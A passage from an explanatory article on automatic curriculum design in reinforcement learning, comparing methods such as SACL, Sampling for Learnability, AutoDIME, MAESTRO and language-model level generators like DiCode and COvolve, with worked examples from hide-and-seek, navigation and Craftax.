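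### Starting in the middle of a game

A competitive game may have no finished state to work back from, but a program can still start episodes partway through. *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* calls the game that begins at a given position a "subgame", and illustrates the benefit with repeated rock-paper-scissors. Player one gets a reward only for winning n rounds in a row, and any draw or loss ends the game. If n is ten and both players choose at random, player one has a 1 in 59,049 chance of winning every round.

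If training begins at the last round instead, player one wins a third of the time. Once the players have learned the value of that position, they can learn the round before it as a single round too, with that value as the prize. A simple learner that works backwards this way learns the ten-round game in fewer than 700 steps of play on average.

The method in the paper, SACL, doesn't need to know which positions come last. It stores positions from past play and starts 70% of episodes from one of them, with the rest beginning at the normal start. It chooses stored positions in proportion to a weight:

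w(s) = α × (average change in predicted value)² + variance of the predictions

The change is measured from the previous round of training, α is a constant, and the variance is taken across several value functions trained in parallel. A high weight means that the predictions are still changing or that the value functions disagree, so the agents probably have more to learn from that position. When the store fills up, SACL keeps positions that are far apart so that they still cover most of the game.

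In a version of the quadrant room with two hiders, one seeker, one box and one ramp, SACL's agents went through all four stages with half as much experience as agents trained by ordinary self-play. The program mostly started the hiders inside the room while they were learning to build forts, and the seeker near the walls while it was learning to use the ramp. It found these starting points using only the value predictions.

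SACL needs a simulator that can restore any stored position. Its agents could also see the whole arena, unlike those in OpenAI's game. When players can't see everything, a good move depends on how likely each hidden arrangement is, and starting from selected positions can distort those odds. SACL learned the Ramp-Use task about as efficiently as VACL, but its developers had first filled its store with the same kind of easy positions.

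### Levels that the agent sometimes solves

Changing the starting position leaves the walls and objects as they were. Rutherford and colleagues choose among different levels by measuring how often the agent succeeds on each, a method they call Sampling for Learnability. In the robot navigation task, the program generates 5,000 random levels, lets the agent play each for 2,000 steps without learning, and keeps the 100 with the highest p(1−p), where p is the agent's success rate on a level. The agent trains on those for 50 updates, and then the program generates another 5,000.

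Averaged over training, the agent solved the selected levels 59% of the time, and their average learnability was 0.22 out of a possible 0.25. Across all the random levels that the program tried, average learnability was only 0.01 and the average success rate was 69%, which means that the agent solved nearly every random level either almost always or almost never. Testing so many levels added little time because the simulator can run thousands at once. A training run in the navigation task took 46 minutes, compared with 42 for plain randomization.

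Rutherford and colleagues' method helped mainly on difficult levels. They tested each agent on 10,000 random solvable levels, then retested it on those where it did worst. Agents trained by their method did better on these worst cases than agents trained by PLR, ACCEL or plain randomization, although all the methods had similar averages over the full set.

They also checked how well the usual estimates of regret identify learnable levels, using 2,500 navigation levels spread evenly across success rates. The estimate based on the agent's best return so far did not correlate with learnability. Positive value loss correlated weakly, but it often gave high scores to levels the agent had already mastered.

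Poor predictions can cause this. Suppose the agent can't tell levels apart by what it sees, so it predicts the same return v everywhere, and each success earns R. Under positive value loss, a success scores R − v and a failure scores 0, so a level with success rate p averages p(R − v), and mastered levels score highest. The other estimate is the best return so far minus the prediction, which is R − v for every level that the agent has solved even once. If v is 0.7R, a level that the agent solves once in a hundred tries and one that it always solves both score 0.3R.

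Part of the improvement comes from leaving out levels the agent always or never solves. When Rutherford and colleagues gave every partly solved level the same score, the agents did worse than with p(1−p) but better than with the older methods. Moving the score's peak slightly away from a 50% success rate made little difference. A formula that peaked at 60% did slightly better in navigation, but one that peaked at 99% did poorly.

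The selected levels were not consistently simple or complex. In navigation, they had slightly fewer walls and slightly longer routes than PLR's levels, and many required a lot of turning. In another test, where each level has its own set of rules, the method chose levels with fewer rules than average throughout training. Starting with few rules would probably have been reasonable there, but counting walls would have been little help in choosing navigation levels.

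This method needs a clear success or failure on each level, and a random generator that produces some useful levels. For games with graded scores, Rutherford and colleagues suggest using the variance of the agent's returns on the same level.

### When two predictions disagree

Win rates can be misleading in a competitive game because an agent may win through skill or because its opponent is weak. Two copies of the same agent in a symmetrical arena each win about half their games, however much they still have to learn. Kanitscheider and Edwards therefore measure how uncertain the agents are about the outcome.

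In their method, AutoDIME, a second reinforcement learning agent, the teacher, places the boxes and the ramp before each hide-and-seek episode. The teacher's reward is the sum over the episode of

½ |V₁(s) − V₂(s)|

where V₁ and V₂ are two value functions that start with different random weights and learn from the same returns. They should come to agree on levels where the agents have stopped improving.

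Kanitscheider and Edwards compared this with two other rewards for the teacher. Value prediction error is the gap between the predicted return and the return used as the training target. Policy disagreement is the difference between the agent's action probabilities and those of a second network trained to imitate it. The table shows the share of training runs that reached the two later stages in the enlarged quadrant arena, with at least eight runs per condition.

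| How the boxes and ramp were placed | Seekers use the ramp | Hiders defend against it |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 60% | 25% |
| Teacher rewarded for policy disagreement | 60% | 36% |
| Teacher rewarded for value disagreement | 100% | 89% |
| Teacher rewarded for value prediction error | 100% | 100% |

Prediction error looks like the best measure here, but it failed in a maze with one agent. The maze has 20 rooms and no doors, and the agent must reach a box. It can drag a ramp to a wall, climb up and walk along the tops of the walls. With random placement, 7% of levels are easy because the agent starts in the same room as the box. In another 7%, it starts in a room with a ramp but no box, so it has to cross the walls. The remaining 86% are impossible because its room has neither.

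All three kinds of teacher began with mostly easy levels, moved on to hard ones, and avoided impossible ones. Agents trained by either disagreement teacher did better on hard levels than agents trained with random placement. Agents trained by the prediction-error teacher did worse, perhaps because it favoured levels whose outcomes remain hard to predict after any amount of practice.

To test this explanation, Kanitscheider and Edwards added a coin toss that made each episode pay either double or nothing. The prediction-error teacher then chose only easy levels throughout training. If the agent would normally earn G, it now gets 0 or 2G, and the best prediction is still G. The error therefore stays at G however much the agent learns, and is largest on easy levels, where the agent earns the most. Two value functions can both learn to predict G, so their disagreement fades.

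Kanitscheider and Edwards point out that a teacher with control over the noise could use it to lower the success rate on a mastered level to a desired value. However, giving their own teacher control over the agents' starting positions as well as the objects' reduced the agents' progress, possibly because the teacher concentrated on too few levels.

### A level and an opponent

The difficulty of a competitive level depends on the other agents in it. In OpenAI's game, the ramps became a problem for hiders only after the seekers learned to use them. *MAESTRO* (Samvelyan, Khan and colleagues, 2023) suggests that a bare arena with nothing to hide behind might be hardest against an opponent that attacks head-on, while winding corridors might be hardest against a defensive one. Like the remark by Parker-Holder and colleagues, this is an illustration and not an experimental result.

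In the empty hide-and-seek arena, if the hider counts as seen only when it is inside the seeker's cone of vision, it does well against a seeker that faces in a random direction but fails against one that keeps it in view. The level's difficulty for the hider is therefore undefined until someone specifies the seeker.

Samvelyan and colleagues give an invented example of an agent's regret on four levels against three opponents:

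| Opponent | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.325 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.325 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.35 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.4 | 0.3 | |

A program that chooses the level and the opponent separately, each by its average regret, would pick level 3 and opponent C, a pair with a regret of 0.4. The highest regret is 0.6, on level 1 against opponent A, although neither has a high average.

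MAESTRO searches for such pairs. Its opponents are frozen copies of the agent from earlier in training, each with its own store of up to 1,000 levels. It usually picks the opponent whose store contains the level with the highest estimated regret, but every opponent has some chance of being picked. About half the time, the agent then trains on a level from that store. Otherwise, as in PLR, it tries out a new random level for the store. MAESTRO freezes the opponents because the regret estimates would soon be wrong if they kept learning.

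One test was LaserTag, in which two agents on a grid try to tag each other with a beam of light. Samvelyan and colleagues trained ten agents with each method and compared them on 13 human-designed levels, with 6,500 games for each pair of methods. MAESTRO's agents had the best overall results in a comparison with six combinations of simpler ways to choose levels and opponents. On average, they also beat specialists trained only on the level being played.

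MAESTRO's levels gained more walls as training went on. The grids grew at first, but shrank again after stronger opponents had joined the pool. Samvelyan and colleagues explain that a small grid makes the agents meet sooner and more often, which is harder against a skilled opponent. So arena size affected regret differently at different stages of training. (The results say little about empty hide-and-seek arenas, because in LaserTag both agents can attack and either can win on a bare grid.)

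MAESTRO has the same weakness as its regret estimate. For LaserTag, Samvelyan and colleagues used the estimate based on the best return so far, which had no correlation with learnability in Rutherford and colleagues' navigation test. Very weak opponents can also be useless. In a two-car racing game, untrained drivers were so poor that Samvelyan and colleagues used ordinary self-play for the first 400 of 4,500 updates before adding any frozen copies of the agent to the pool. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) extends environment design to pairs of tasks and levels.

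### Levels written by language models

Most of these methods choose levels from a generator with a fixed list of settings. Several recent systems instead have a language model write the levels as code, which lets it change the rules as well as the layout, but they still need a starting point.

*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (Mitsides, Faldor and Cully, 2026) introduces DiCode, which trains an agent for the survival game Craftax. Training begins on levels prepared in advance. To make a new level, DiCode picks a parent level that the agent solves at least half the time, but whose existing variations it solves less than a quarter of the time. It favours parents with high learnability. It then gives a language model a description of the parent and the agent's success rates, and the model writes a level meant to fill the gap between the parent and its variations.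 The agent always spends 20% of its training on the full game.

DiCode's agents had an average return 17% higher than those of the best competing method. They also won some late-game fights that agents trained by earlier methods never won. Mitsides and colleagues found that the language model sometimes made levels harder by removing resources it had provided earlier. This reverses a simplest-first curriculum, because the easier levels contain more.

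DiCode also had to reward the agent for achieving each level's own goal. Without this bonus, the agent collected the easy rewards of the ordinary game instead of practicing the skill that the level was supposed to teach. The language model then couldn't tell whether a low success rate meant that the level was too hard or that the agent was pursuing other rewards.

*COvolve* (Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) starts its maze experiments with an empty grid. The language model GPT-5.2 then makes the grid larger and adds walls, locked doors and keys. In each round, the program keeps the new level on which the current mix of policies succeeds least often. This rule would favour impossible levels, so handwritten checks reject mazes that have no solution.

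The empty grid is a safe start for COvolve because it is easy to cross. The language model also writes the policies, which can include a standard route-finding algorithm from the beginning. A network with random weights has no such algorithm, so COvolve does not test whether an untrained agent should begin with an empty level. *Anchor-and-Harvest Curriculum* (2026) returns to Craftax with a curriculum that uses no language model.

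### The first success

Like ACCEL's scores, all these measurements become useless if an agent gets the same result on every level it can try. The value functions in SACL and AutoDIME may differ at first because their starting weights are random, but those differences don't show which levels are useful, and they disappear as the functions converge to the same constant. Kanitscheider and Edwards acknowledge that their teacher's reward vanishes if the agents never get any reward.

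One reply is that a broad random generator will usually produce a few levels a beginner can solve. In the doorless maze, 7% of random levels were easy, so a sample of 20 would have about a 77% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 100 would almost always include one. OpenAI's hide-and-seek generator probably helped its agents in the same way, because with random walls in every arena, an untrained hider will sometimes wander out of sight.

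This reply weakens as the number of design settings grows, and Rutherford and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method. Suppose a beginner can solve a level only if each of d independent settings falls in the easiest tenth of its range. A random level meets that condition with probability 1/10^d. A sample of 5,000 levels has a 99% chance of including at least one such level with three settings, 39% with four and 0.5% with six. The program also has to identify the level. If a beginner succeeds there once in a hundred attempts, ten attempts will include a success less than 10% of the time.

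When random sampling doesn't produce a first success, someone has to supply one. Florensa and colleagues provided a finished state, and the SACL work used easy positions for the ramp task. A recorded demonstration can also work. *Automated curriculum generation for Policy Gradients from Demonstrations* (2019) builds the stages of a reverse curriculum from the states along a demonstration. This requires a person or program that can already do the task, but one good recording may be enough to get training started.

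If only line of sight counts, none of this would help a hider in an arena that is always empty. No starting position is hidden, so there is no finished state to work back from and nothing to demonstrate. The generator must be able to add a wall or some boxes.
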